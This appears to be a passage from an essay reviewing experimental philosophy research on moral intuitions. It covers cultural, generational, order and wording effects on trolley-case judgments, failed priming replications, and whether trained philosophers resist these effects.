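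The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), that the Yasawans had judged every offense equally mildly. Perhaps they thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. Clark Barrett conceded that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain some or all of the variation. But he argued that the study had measured moral judgments, because answers about badness, punishment and reputation were correlated. That is a good argument for most of the societies, but people who always point to the middle will also give matching answers to all three questions.

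A later study makes it less likely that the scale alone explains the Yasawan result. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe an experiment in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting people to consider a character's thoughts also affected the Yasawans more than the others. The Yasawans may therefore understand that intentions matter but pay less attention to them unless prompted.

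Barrett and Saxe argue that no society in the 2016 study ignored people's reasons. People in every society assigned less blame to someone who acted in self-defense or who hit a person blocking the way to a fire. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well, and so may judge that a man who does this has done wrong even if he mistakenly believes the substance is harmless. Americans similarly hold companies liable for some injuries that nobody intended or could have foreseen.

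Beliefs about consequences can have the same effect. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on a whole community even if the couple did not know they were related. They understand the role of intention well when they consider other offenses, but they respond to unwitting incest as one might to an accidental fire, which someone has to put out whoever is to blame.

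Some disagreement remains after these explanations. In Los Angeles, people almost completely excused a man who punched a stranger in the reasonable but mistaken belief that his son was under attack. In several other societies, people judged him nearly as harshly as if he had made no mistake. Barrett and Saxe think that everyone may accept reasonable mistakes as an excuse but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. But how careful a person must be before hitting someone is partly a moral question, so this still looks like a genuine moral difference, though a much narrower one than a disagreement about whether intentions matter.

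### Older and younger people

Moral verdicts also differ between generations. In a 2018 paper, Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman asked whether people have come to see sacrifice as more permissible. Stich and Machery list two of the paper's studies, with 4,134 and 9,337 participants, as showing differences by age. Awad and colleagues summarize the result as a steady rise in approval in cases like Push over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. This rise may partly explain why 51% of Awad and colleagues' own young sample approved of pushing.

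A difference between old and young people in a single survey could mean that people grow stricter as they age or that each generation keeps the standards it grew up with. Awad and colleagues describe the result as a change over time, which favors the second explanation. Parents and children in one country usually share a language and know roughly the same facts about trolleys, so some explanations that work for the Yali are less convincing here. But younger people may have met trolley cases before, or may worry less about how it sounds to say they would push. If the generations share a concept of wrongness and such influences don't account for the whole change, one generation has been making more moral mistakes than the other.

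### Comparison with intuitions about knowledge

On the figures alone, verdicts about trolley cases vary more across cultures than verdicts about Gettier cases. Approval in Push ranges from 22% in China to 78% in the Nicaraguan village, whereas 70% to 90% of participants at almost every site denied that Paul knew when asked the contrastive question. The cultural gap over Switch is closer in size to the gap over the Gödel case.

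These figures do not establish that moral intuitions in general vary more than intuitions about knowledge. Psychologists chose trolley cases because they set two moral considerations against each other, whereas a Gettier case has an answer that most philosophers find obvious. People everywhere might agree that it is wrong to kill five strangers for fun, and a comparison that used this case would make moral intuitions look more stable than intuitions about knowledge. Researchers have also asked moral questions in more of the small-scale societies, where people gave the most unusual answers. Finally, a person's answer about Push may affect what their neighbors think of them, while an answer about Paul's wife probably won't.

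It also matters whether we compare rankings or levels. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe argues that a single result can show both a difference between groups and a surprising similarity. In one of his examples, a mayor signs a contract that he believes will help people, but someone has secretly swapped it for another contract that happens to help them too. Most people deny that the mayor knew he would help. But if both contracts harm people, they tend to say that he knew he would cause harm. Researchers found this pattern first in Western participants and later in China and South Korea.

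Subtle patterns can therefore recur across cultures in judgments about knowledge as well as about trolleys. The example also makes moral and epistemic judgments harder to separate, because whether people think the mayor knew something depends partly on whether what he did was bad. A fair comparison would need moral and epistemic cases of similar difficulty, the same kind of question, and the same participants.

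## How order and wording change people's judgments

People in different cultures may disagree about a case because they have different concepts, but that doesn't explain why verdicts change when researchers reword the case or present a different one first. Researchers have found such effects mainly in moral judgments and choices. Similar findings about judgments about knowledge, and about the influence of dirt and bad smells on judgment, have mostly failed to replicate.

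### The rescue problem

When Tversky and Kahneman described the certain program as one under which 200 of the 600 people "will be saved", 72% of participants preferred it to the gamble. When they described it as one under which 400 people "will die", only 22% did.

They explained this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point set by the wording. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so that every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests starting from no deaths, so that every victim is a loss. They also assumed that each further life gained or lost makes less difference than the one before. For illustration, let the felt size of a gain or loss be the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600/3, or about 8.2, so the certain program looks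 better. Losing 400 people for certain counts as −√400, or −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 counts as −2√600/3, or about −16.3. The gamble now looks better, though only the starting point has changed.

Kahneman later drew a stronger conclusion, quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*. He thought that in some cases people have no underlying preference for the wording to distort, and "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". According to the notes, there is not yet enough evidence to say whether this is true of ethical judgments.

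The people in the experiment may not have made a mistake. Those who think the two programs equally good may choose either, and a population of them could produce the 72% and the 22% without any false judgments. But someone who thinks that we should never gamble with lives we could save for certain would be making a mistake if she chose the gamble under either wording. Researchers could separate the two kinds of people by making one program slightly better. People who had been indifferent would then choose the better program under either wording, so indifference could not explain any remaining gap.

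The psychologist David Mandel has defended even the people with firm preferences. He reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so the certain program may save more. Likewise, he reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400", so the program may save fewer than 200. The gamble's figure of 600 can't be exceeded, because it is everybody. A person who wants to save as many lives as possible should then choose the certain program under the first wording and the gamble under the second, as most participants did. In 2014, Mandel reported that the effect disappeared when he specified that the numbers were exact.

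In the original problem, readers are asked to assume that the figures are "the exact scientific estimate" of the consequences, which makes the "at least" reading less natural. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, call this kind of reply controversial and think it has to be argued case by case. Still, given Mandel's reading and the possibility of indifference, the rescue problem is weak evidence that people make moral errors, though much better evidence that wording affects what they choose.

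### "Save" and "kill" in other cases

A trolley case is a better test, because the judgment that turning the trolley is wrong contradicts the judgment that it is not wrong. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas in a "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas, with the same outcomes, in a "save" wording. Participants were more likely to agree with flipping the switch when they read that it would save five people than when they read that it would kill one person.

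In the trolley case, "save" draws attention to the five people and "kill" to the one, whereas "saved" and "die" in the rescue problem divide up the same 600 people. Every reader knows what will happen to all six, so the change of emphasis adds no facts about the case. A reader may take "kill" as a hint that the writer thinks the one death matters most. That might explain why the reader's verdict changes, but it would not justify the change, because the writer's opinion has no bearing on whether turning the trolley is wrong.

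Researchers have also varied who acts. In a 2008 experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 65% of participants thought it permissible for "you" to flip the switch, compared with 90% for "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is morally irrelevant, since readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but nothing comparable about John. This is a fair reason not to count such results as evidence of error, though it is hard to see which of these facts would make flipping the switch impermissible for so many people.

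McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, to estimate how large wording effects usually are. They included only experiments that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same outcomes. When each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). For a yes-or-no question on which people are about evenly divided, this corresponds to roughly 40% answering "yes" under one wording and 60% under the other. Tversky and Kahneman's original effect was much larger than this average, at more than 1.2 standard deviations.

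The average effect is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, and that many results were almost exactly at the threshold of statistical significance. When they added 93 hypothetical missing results to correct for this, the average fell to 0.22, which is equivalent to a gap of about nine percentage points when judgments are split about evenly.

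The average is also weak evidence about moral judgment in general. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of case, 116 came from the original rescue problem and 91 from close variants of it. The average effect was 0.53 for the variants and 0.46 for the variants and the other 36 effects combined, so those 36 must have been considerably smaller, perhaps around 0.3. The researchers meant to exclude studies that asked only for a choice or preference, but the rescue problem asks people which program they would favor. The doubts about whether opposite answers to it involve an error therefore apply to most of the meta-analysis.

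### Why Push changes Switch more than Switch changes Push

People's judgments about trolley cases depend on which case they read first. The table gives figures that Demaree-Cotton collected from three studies. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) used Switch and Push. Liao and colleagues (2012) asked participants about Loop, in which the one person's body stops the trolley, after they had read either Switch or Push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) presented five cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable, and had only 25 people in each order.

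| Study | Verdict | Milder case first | Harsher case first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues | Acting in Switch is acceptable | 94% | 78% |
| Lanteri and colleagues | Acting in Push is acceptable | 46% | 48% |
| Liao and colleagues | Acting in Loop is not permissible | 34% | 56% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | He should not act in Switch | 32% | 68% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | He should not act in Drop | 52% | 80% |
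| Wiegmann and colleagues | He should not act in Push | 76% | 80% |

People judge Switch more harshly after reading Push, but reading Switch first has little effect on how they judge Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found a much smaller effect on Push than on Switch, and the philosophers in their study shifted no less than other people. Petrinovich and O'Neill found the same asymmetry with a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Reading the surgeon case first changed verdicts on Switch, but not vice versa. Lanteri and colleagues' participants were almost evenly divided about pushing and could have moved in either direction, so the fact that most people condemn pushing cannot fully explain the asymmetry.

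Knobe describes an explanation that Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014. In Switch, turning the trolley starts two separate chains of events, one that saves five people and another that kills one person. Readers can follow the first and pay little attention to the second. Push has only one chain, because the man's death stops the trolley, so nobody can think about the rescue without thinking about the killing. Someone who reads Push first has the victim in mind when she comes to Switch, sees that the person on the sidetrack is in a similar position, and judges the act more harshly. If she reads Switch first, she thinks mainly about the rescue, but Push then makes her think about the victim anyway.

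Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which a man can push three people out of the trolley's path, though doing so will kill someone else. As with Switch, most people are fairly willing to approve. But the push that saves the three also leads to the death, so readers should notice the victim regardless of which cases they read first. As predicted, the researchers found no order effect, although Knobe says their study could have missed a small one.

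Knobe concludes that Switch is special and that other trolley cases do not show order effects in the same way. The table gives some reason to doubt this. Verdicts on Drop changed by 28 percentage points, though the man's death is as plainly the means of rescue there as in Push. Verdicts on Loop changed by 22 points. Loop might still fit the causal explanation if readers see the turn onto the side track as what saves the five and overlook the body that stops the trolley. Drop is harder to fit, but with groups of 25, someone would need to repeat the experiment before drawing a firm conclusion from that result.

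A wish to be consistent could also produce the asymmetry. Someone who has just refused to push a man can easily stay consistent by refusing to flip the switch, but someone who has just approved of flipping the switch would have to approve of the push, which many people find repellent. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people seek consistency when they consider the two cases together. Participants who saw only one case mostly favored acting in Switch and disapproved of it in Push. Those who saw both tended to give up the distinction between intended and incidental deaths, and either approved of acting in both cases or rejected it in both.

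Comparing acts can even reverse how people rank them. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments in which people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly and save many than to kill one person indirectly and save a few. When they compared the two acts, they thought the indirect killing was worse, probably because the number of people saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

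*Framing Effects* suggests that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who built much of her work on comparing trolley cases, could defend these effects by saying that reading one case draws attention to a morally relevant feature of another. People who have read both cases would then be better judges of Switch than people who have read only Switch. This reply fits side-by-side comparison better than it fits the order effect. If Push taught readers that killing someone as a means is especially bad, Switch should look better by contrast, since nobody uses the person on the sidetrack as a means, but it looks worse. Researchers could also test this reply by letting people who began with Switch revise their verdict after reading Push. If Push teaches readers something, these people should learn it too, and the two groups should end up agreeing.

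### Truetemp and effects that did not replicate

In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported an order effect on the Truetemp case, in which a man has a perfect sense of temperature without knowing it. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that he knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when people read the case first, 2.4 when they read it after a clear case of expert knowledge, and 3.2 when they read it after a case of a man with a lucky hunch about a coin. People seemed to judge the man's belief by contrast with the case they had just read.

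Philosophers cited this result widely, but the statistical evidence was weak. The probabilities of getting differences this large by chance were all close to the 5% threshold, and the one for the clear case of knowledge was just above it. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports that Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no significant effect. Ziółkowski and several colleagues then tested 1,626 people, and Knobe reports that the averages were almost the same in all three conditions. One related experiment with a yes-or-no question did find an effect, with 39% saying that the man knows when they read the case first, compared with 57% when they read it after the case of the hunch. Another experiment, which used Lehrer's original wording, found no significant difference. An order effect may therefore exist under some conditions, but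 the evidence no longer supports treating it as a general feature of the case.

The failure to replicate the order effect does not show that people's verdicts on Truetemp are reliable. In Ziółkowski's data, some participants said that the man knows, some denied it, and many were uncertain, in much the same proportions regardless of what they had read beforehand. People therefore still disagree about whether the case refutes reliabilism about knowledge.

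Effects of people's surroundings have held up less well. In one experiment, participants who washed their hands after watching a disgusting film scene made different moral judgments from those who didn't. The effect was 0.85 standard deviations in the original and 0.01 in a replication. In another experiment, 57 people tasted a sweet, neutral or bitter drink, and the bitter one seemed to make their moral judgments much harsher. A replication with 1,137 people found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies that exposed people to disgusting things, such as filthy desks or the sound of vomiting. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

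Attempts to make people more or less reflective have had similarly little influence on their verdicts. In one experiment, participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of numbers and pressing a button at every 5. They took longer to approve sacrificing one person to save more, but they approved it just as often as people without the task. Other researchers had reported that people became more willing to sacrifice one for many if they first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, but a replication with 729 people found no significant change. Markus Kneer and colleagues found no sign that verdicts on several philosophical cases, including Gettier cases and the Gödel case, changed when people were made to wait, paid for good answers, asked to justify their answers, or prompted to think analytically.

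This last result is awkward for defenders who blame unwelcome verdicts on haste. A short delay falls far short of Bealer's ideal conditions, but it is one of the few improvements a survey can make, and it does not seem to change people's verdicts. However, the researchers did not test whether a delay reduces the effects of order and wording on trolley cases.

Psychologists once took effects of surroundings and effects of wording as evidence for the same conclusion, that almost anything can sway a judgment. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) thinks psychologists should now separate the two. He suggests that someone affected by the wording of the rescue problem has three intuitions: that the certain program is right under the first wording, that the gamble is right under the second, and that the right answer cannot differ between the two. These intuitions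 are inconsistent, but each may be stable. Knobe finds that he has all three at once, much as a visual illusion persists after we know it is one.

Bealer could accept this, since his own intuition about the naive comprehension axiom persists in the same way. But Knobe can infer from the third intuition only that one of the other two is mistaken, not which one. Most experiments also give each participant only one wording, so they cannot show how many people share all three of Knobe's intuitions.

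### Whether moral intuitions need outside support

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects, in which he includes order effects, undermine moral intuitionism. This is the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. His argument runs as follows, in Demaree-Cotton's presentation:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we are not justified in holding them unless we can confirm them by inference from something else.
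2. If framing effects influence moral intuitions in some circumstances, the intuitions are not reliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. Therefore, in those circumstances, we are not justified in holding our moral intuitions without confirmation by inference.

He also extends the conclusion to untested intuitions. He says we should assign a particular intuition the large probability of error that we assign to moral intuitions in general, until we have a special reason to think it is more reliable than most.

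Demaree-Cotton rejects the second premise as it stands, because a process can be open to some influence and still usually give the right answer. Its reliability depends on how likely a frame is to determine a verdict, which Sinnott-Armstrong did not estimate. Demaree-Cotton found that in the published studies that asked for moral judgments, the share of people giving a certain verdict differed between versions by about 20 percentage points on average. She concluded that even a judgment open to framing has about an 80% chance of being the same under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% probability of error as an example of too much. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably enough for a belief to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it.

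Her arithmetic is correct, and the 30 results she counts as framing effects have a mean of 79.8%. But this is a simple average, so groups of 25 count as much as far larger ones. Half of the results also come from a single study, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012. Those 15 average 87%, compared with 73% for the other 15. But she also left out 12 comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, and including them at face value would raise the overall average to 84%. On the other hand, she excluded the rescue problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's "save" and "kill" wordings, because the questions did not clearly ask for a moral judgment.

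McDonald and colleagues also raise a more basic problem with the method. People who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the average difference, so her 80% is an upper limit on stability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong avoided this problem by giving everyone both versions, for four types of framing, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But some people would have changed their answers even if they had read the same version twice, so a fair count of framing effects has to subtract those changes.

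Stable judgments can also be unreliable, because disagreement among people who see the same version adds to the error. In Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's results for Switch, 32% of people in one order and 68% in the other said that the man should not act. Averaged across the two orders, half of those verdicts were wrong, whichever answer is right. In Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello's results, an average of 14% of verdicts were wrong if turning the trolley is acceptable, and 86% were wrong if it is not. Demaree-Cotton's method gives 64% reliability for the first set of results and 84% for the second, whichever answer is right.

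Outside the laboratory, several frames may affect a judgment at once, as Demaree-Cotton recognizes. If three frames each independently had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nobody knows whether frames combine in this way. The studies in her table also don't show whether everyone is susceptible to framing about a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are susceptible all the time.

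Her best argument is about cases that nobody has tested. Psychologists mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. A change of wording seems unlikely to persuade anyone that torturing a child for fun is fine. But order does affect some ordinary judgments. In a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. When participants read first about a buyer who was a stranger and then about one who was a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. Participants were comparing two lies, and the result gives no reason to think that order would lead people to approve of either. Framing seems to mostly affect close comparisons and hard choices, which are also the judgments that philosophers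 use to decide between moral theories.

Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that anyone who trusts an intuition because it belongs to a safe class relies on an inference about that class. Demaree-Cotton answers that the inference only removes a reason for doubt. Someone who checks that her glasses are clean before looking at a clock does not infer the time from the state of her glasses. This seems right, but it helps only people whose intuitions belong to a safe class, and it leaves open how safe a class must be. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argues against the philosopher Joshua May that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of moral judgments in small ways. In their 2021 paper, McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable rate of error depends on what is at stake, and that moral mistakes can have serious consequences.

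Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is less of a problem for Bealer than for an intuitionist, because Bealer's procedure tests each intuition against others. But those others can provide independent support only if the same framing has not influenced them too. A philosopher who always describes sacrifices as killings may have a dozen intuitions that agree with one another because of that word.

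## Whether professional philosophers are less affected

Most participants in these experiments had no training in philosophy, whereas the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence usually come from people who have worked on the relevant concepts for years. Defenders of the method of cases therefore reply that the findings do not carry over to trained philosophers, an argument called the expertise defense. Researchers have since tested it, mostly with moral cases, and found that order and wording affect philosophers' verdicts too, though perhaps less than other people's in a few cases.

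### What training is supposed to improve

Ludwig thinks that judging a case solely from competence with its concepts is a skill, and that students learn it by studying philosophy. Gettier cases seem easy to him, but he thinks other cases may require complex inferences, and that moral cases often take considerable effort because the reader has to screen out distractions. If he is right, we should expect beginners to make mistakes about moral cases in particular.

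In a 2011 paper, Timothy Williamson turned the defense into an argument about the burden of proof. He argued that the experiments gave no reason to trust trained philosophers less when they judge thought experiments than when they do other intellectual work. Critics would first have to show that philosophers were no better at judging thought experiments than the people surveyed. Such arguments depend on a rule about who has to prove what. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, doubts that philosophers have a usable one. He considers rules based on the form of a claim, on how strongly people believe it and on the consequences, and concludes that none of them helps.

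The defense fits Bealer's account well. Years of work on the concept of knowledge should remove gaps and errors in a person's understanding of it, and practice with invented cases should make her a more careful reader. Philosophers would then be closer than students to the ideal that Bealer's guarantee describes. This also makes variation among philosophers a bigger problem for him than variation among students. The weakest premise in the argument against the guarantee is that the people surveyed fully understood the concept, and this premise is most plausible when they are specialists.

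Training might also produce agreement without improving anyone's understanding, a worry Machery and his colleagues raised in their 2004 paper on the Gödel case. Philosophy departments select and train students intensively, so the intuitions philosophers share may just be the ones their teachers reinforced. Students who thought "Gödel" refers to Schmidt may have changed their minds or given up philosophy of language.

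According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, the defense requires that philosophers' moral intuitions both differ from other people's and be less open to irrelevant influences. The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks it would be enough for philosophers' intuitions to be better in general, even if irrelevant factors influenced them just as much.

### The feedback objection

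Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, looked for evidence that training improves philosophers' intuitions, whether through better concepts, better theories or more skill with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to believe that it does. They relied on psychological research about other professions. Experts outperform novices at forecasting the weather, judging livestock and playing chess, but generally not in clinical psychiatry, long-term political forecasting or financial advice. Feedback seems to explain the difference. Trainee weather forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were wrong, whereas someone predicting the next decade's politics has to wait years and may still be able to explain away a failure.

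Steve Clarke drew a stronger conclusion in 2013, which Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, sets out as follows:

1. In all the fields that researchers have examined where professionals have accurate intuitions, they can improve them through clear, reliable and timely feedback.
2. Philosophers do not get such feedback on their intuitions.
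3. Therefore, philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions.

Clarke gives the example of a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. She soon finds out whether she was right, and can adjust her later judgments. A philosopher who judges that the man in the Truetemp case lacks knowledge gets no such feedback.

Philosophy students get plenty of criticism from teachers and classmates. Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers receive sufficient feedback on the quality of their intuitions. But criticism from other philosophers shows a student whether they agree with her, and they may all be making the same mistake. Criticism is more useful when it exposes a conflict between two of her own intuitions, since one of them must be false whatever anyone else thinks. Bealer relies on this kind of correction, but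 it can't reveal a mistake that fits with everything else the student finds intuitive.

Bach makes three replies to Clarke. Most of the research on feedback concerns predictions and similar practical tasks, and analyzing the concept of knowledge doesn't involve predicting an event. Many of the studies also judged experts against simple statistical formulas, and philosophy has no such formulas. Finally, the research includes tasks at which people become expert without much direct feedback, and Bach thinks philosophical theorizing is more like these.

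These replies weaken Clarke's conclusion that philosophers' intuitions are probably inaccurate. They are less effective against Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues, who say only that nobody has shown that training helps. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses the common argument that we trust mathematicians and physicists despite ordinary people's mistakes, and so should trust philosophers too. But we can check mathematicians' and physicists' results by proof and experiment, so we do not have to infer their reliability from their training.

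In *Why don't philosophers do their intuition practice?* (2019), James Andow argues that if philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, practice should improve them further, which makes philosophers' reluctance to practice puzzling. Bealer could answer that intuitions improve when we understand a concept better, and that repeating verdicts on trolley cases need not improve our understanding.

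Irrelevant factors can influence even experts. Bach cites studies in which chess masters abandoned the correct solution to a problem because they had just worked on an unrelated one. These masters still understand chess better than beginners do. Buckwalter, in *Intuition Fail*, similarly suggests that the evidence against philosophers may reflect limitations that experts in other fields share. An order effect among philosophers would therefore not refute Devitt's modest version of the defense. However, philosophers have no record comparable to the results that show a chess master is better than a beginner.

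### Order effects among philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) was the first large test of the defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order in which philosophers, other academics and people outside universities saw moral cases. They used trolley cases, pairs about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, and pairs that compare causing harm with failing to prevent it. The order effects were about the same size in all the groups.

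In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. Half the participants first read instructions to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions apparently had some effect, because these participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for everyone else.

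The table gives the share of people in the two studies who rated both trolley acts as equally good or bad.

| Study and group | Switch first | Switch second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, people outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| 2012, other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| 2012, philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| 2012, philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
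| 2015, all participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% | 21 points |
| 2015, all participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% | 24 points |
| 2015, professors specializing in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% | 30 points |
| 2015, remaining philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% | 10 points |

As in earlier studies, most of the change came from Switch. Its average rating in 2015 was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad. People who had just condemned a push or a drop no longer saw flipping the switch as mildly good.

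Instructions to reflect changed people's verdicts, but the order of the cases still mattered about as much. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated the two acts alike, compared with 54% of the others. If the order effect came from haste, the extra time should have reduced it. However, a minute or two of thought is much less than philosophers give to a case they write about.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no sign that the order effect was smaller among the 77% of philosophers who were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, or the 20% who claimed expertise. If anything, it was slightly larger in these groups.

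The comparison with other academics is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Calculating from the last two rows of the table, about 39% of all the philosophers rated the acts alike when Switch came first and 53% when it came second, compared with about 33% and 60% of the other academics. The philosophers' shift was about half as large, roughly 14 points against 27. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report this difference as a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). The philosophers could have a real advantage that the study was too small to establish. But in 2012 the philosophers had shifted slightly more than the others, and in 2015 the ethics professors, who should have been the steadiest, shifted most. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that philosophical training protects people from order effects in trolley cases.

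### Wording among philosophers

The philosophers did no better with the rescue problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a disease that threatened 800 people and a nuclear accident that threatened 600. In whichever case participants read first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when they described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, which was not a significant difference. This is stronger evidence against an advantage for philosophers than the trolley cases provide, because the philosophers shifted slightly more than the others and the margin of error makes it unlikely that they are much less susceptible.

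Each participant then read the other case in the opposite wording, and the preferences moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this result against David Mandel, who thinks people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If he were right, they argue, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case as on the first. They also argue that experts should then have shown a smaller effect, because they would be more likely to realize that the numbers were exact. The first argument is weaker than the second, because someone who noticed how similar the two cases were might have tried to answer consistently, which would reduce the effect in the second case whatever had caused it in the first.

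Philosophers who were indifferent between the two programs did not necessarily make a moral mistake, but the trolley results are harder to excuse this way.

### How much error the order effect implies

Whether Push and Switch are morally alike is a yes-or-no question, so the error bound applies. The share of people who rated them alike differed by 21 points between the two orders. If the order of the cases makes no difference to whether the acts are alike, at least 10.5% of these judgments were wrong, on average across the two orders. The total is higher once we add the disagreement within each order:

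| Group | Minimum from the shift alone | Average error if the acts are alike | Average error if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 10.5% | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 12% | 42% | 58% |
| Ethics professors, both pairs | 15% | 59% | 41% |

The figures for the ethics professors combine Push and Drop, and assume either that both are like Switch or that neither is. In every row, people were wrong at least a third of the time, mostly because they disagreed with others who had read the cases in the same order.

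These figures are approximate because someone who thinks one act slightly worse than the other might still give both a 5 on the scale, and would then count as having judged them alike. Even so, the figures cast doubt on Devitt's suggestion that philosophers could be better in general despite being just as easily influenced. If specialists in ethics were much more accurate than other people about these cases, they should agree with one another more than other people do.

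### Principles chosen to fit the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked in 2012 about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which condemns killing as a means more than killing as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push endorsed this principle, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of the moral luck cases, the shares were 70% and 28%. Among ethicists with PhDs, they were 62% and 29%. The order did not have this effect on people without philosophical training, perhaps because they did not notice that the principle applied to the cases.

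Schwitzgebel suggests that the order of the cases influenced these philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. In a comment on the post, Jeremy Pierce objected that choosing principles to fit one's judgments about cases is a good way to do ethics. He has a point, since the method of cases also moves from judgments about cases to principles. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what influenced the judgments. A philosopher who adopts a principle because it fits her verdicts on Switch and Push may not realize that she would have judged them differently in another order.

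But the effect on principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The confidence interval excludes a shift as large as the original 16 points. However, the later study included Drop, left out the moral luck cases and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to tell whether the first result was due to chance.

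The failed replication suggests that philosophers' judgments are stable, but it provides little evidence that they are accurate. About 60% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine whichever case they read first, so about 40% were wrong if it is true and about 60% if it is false. The other academics were only a little more evenly divided.

### Five other framings

Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five kinds of framing already known to psychologists. The simplest, which they call Focus, resembles a trolley case. A shark is swimming toward five people. Carl, on the pier, can save them by making loud noises that will draw the shark toward him, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. One version of the statement said "which will result in"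 the five being saved, and the other said "which will result in" the fisherman being killed.

Prospect was a version of the rescue problem. Accounting was based on the finding that people treat the same cost differently depending on which mental budget they assign it to. Perspective varied whether the participant or someone else was acting. Decoy was based on the finding that an option can look better when a clearly inferior version of it is also available.

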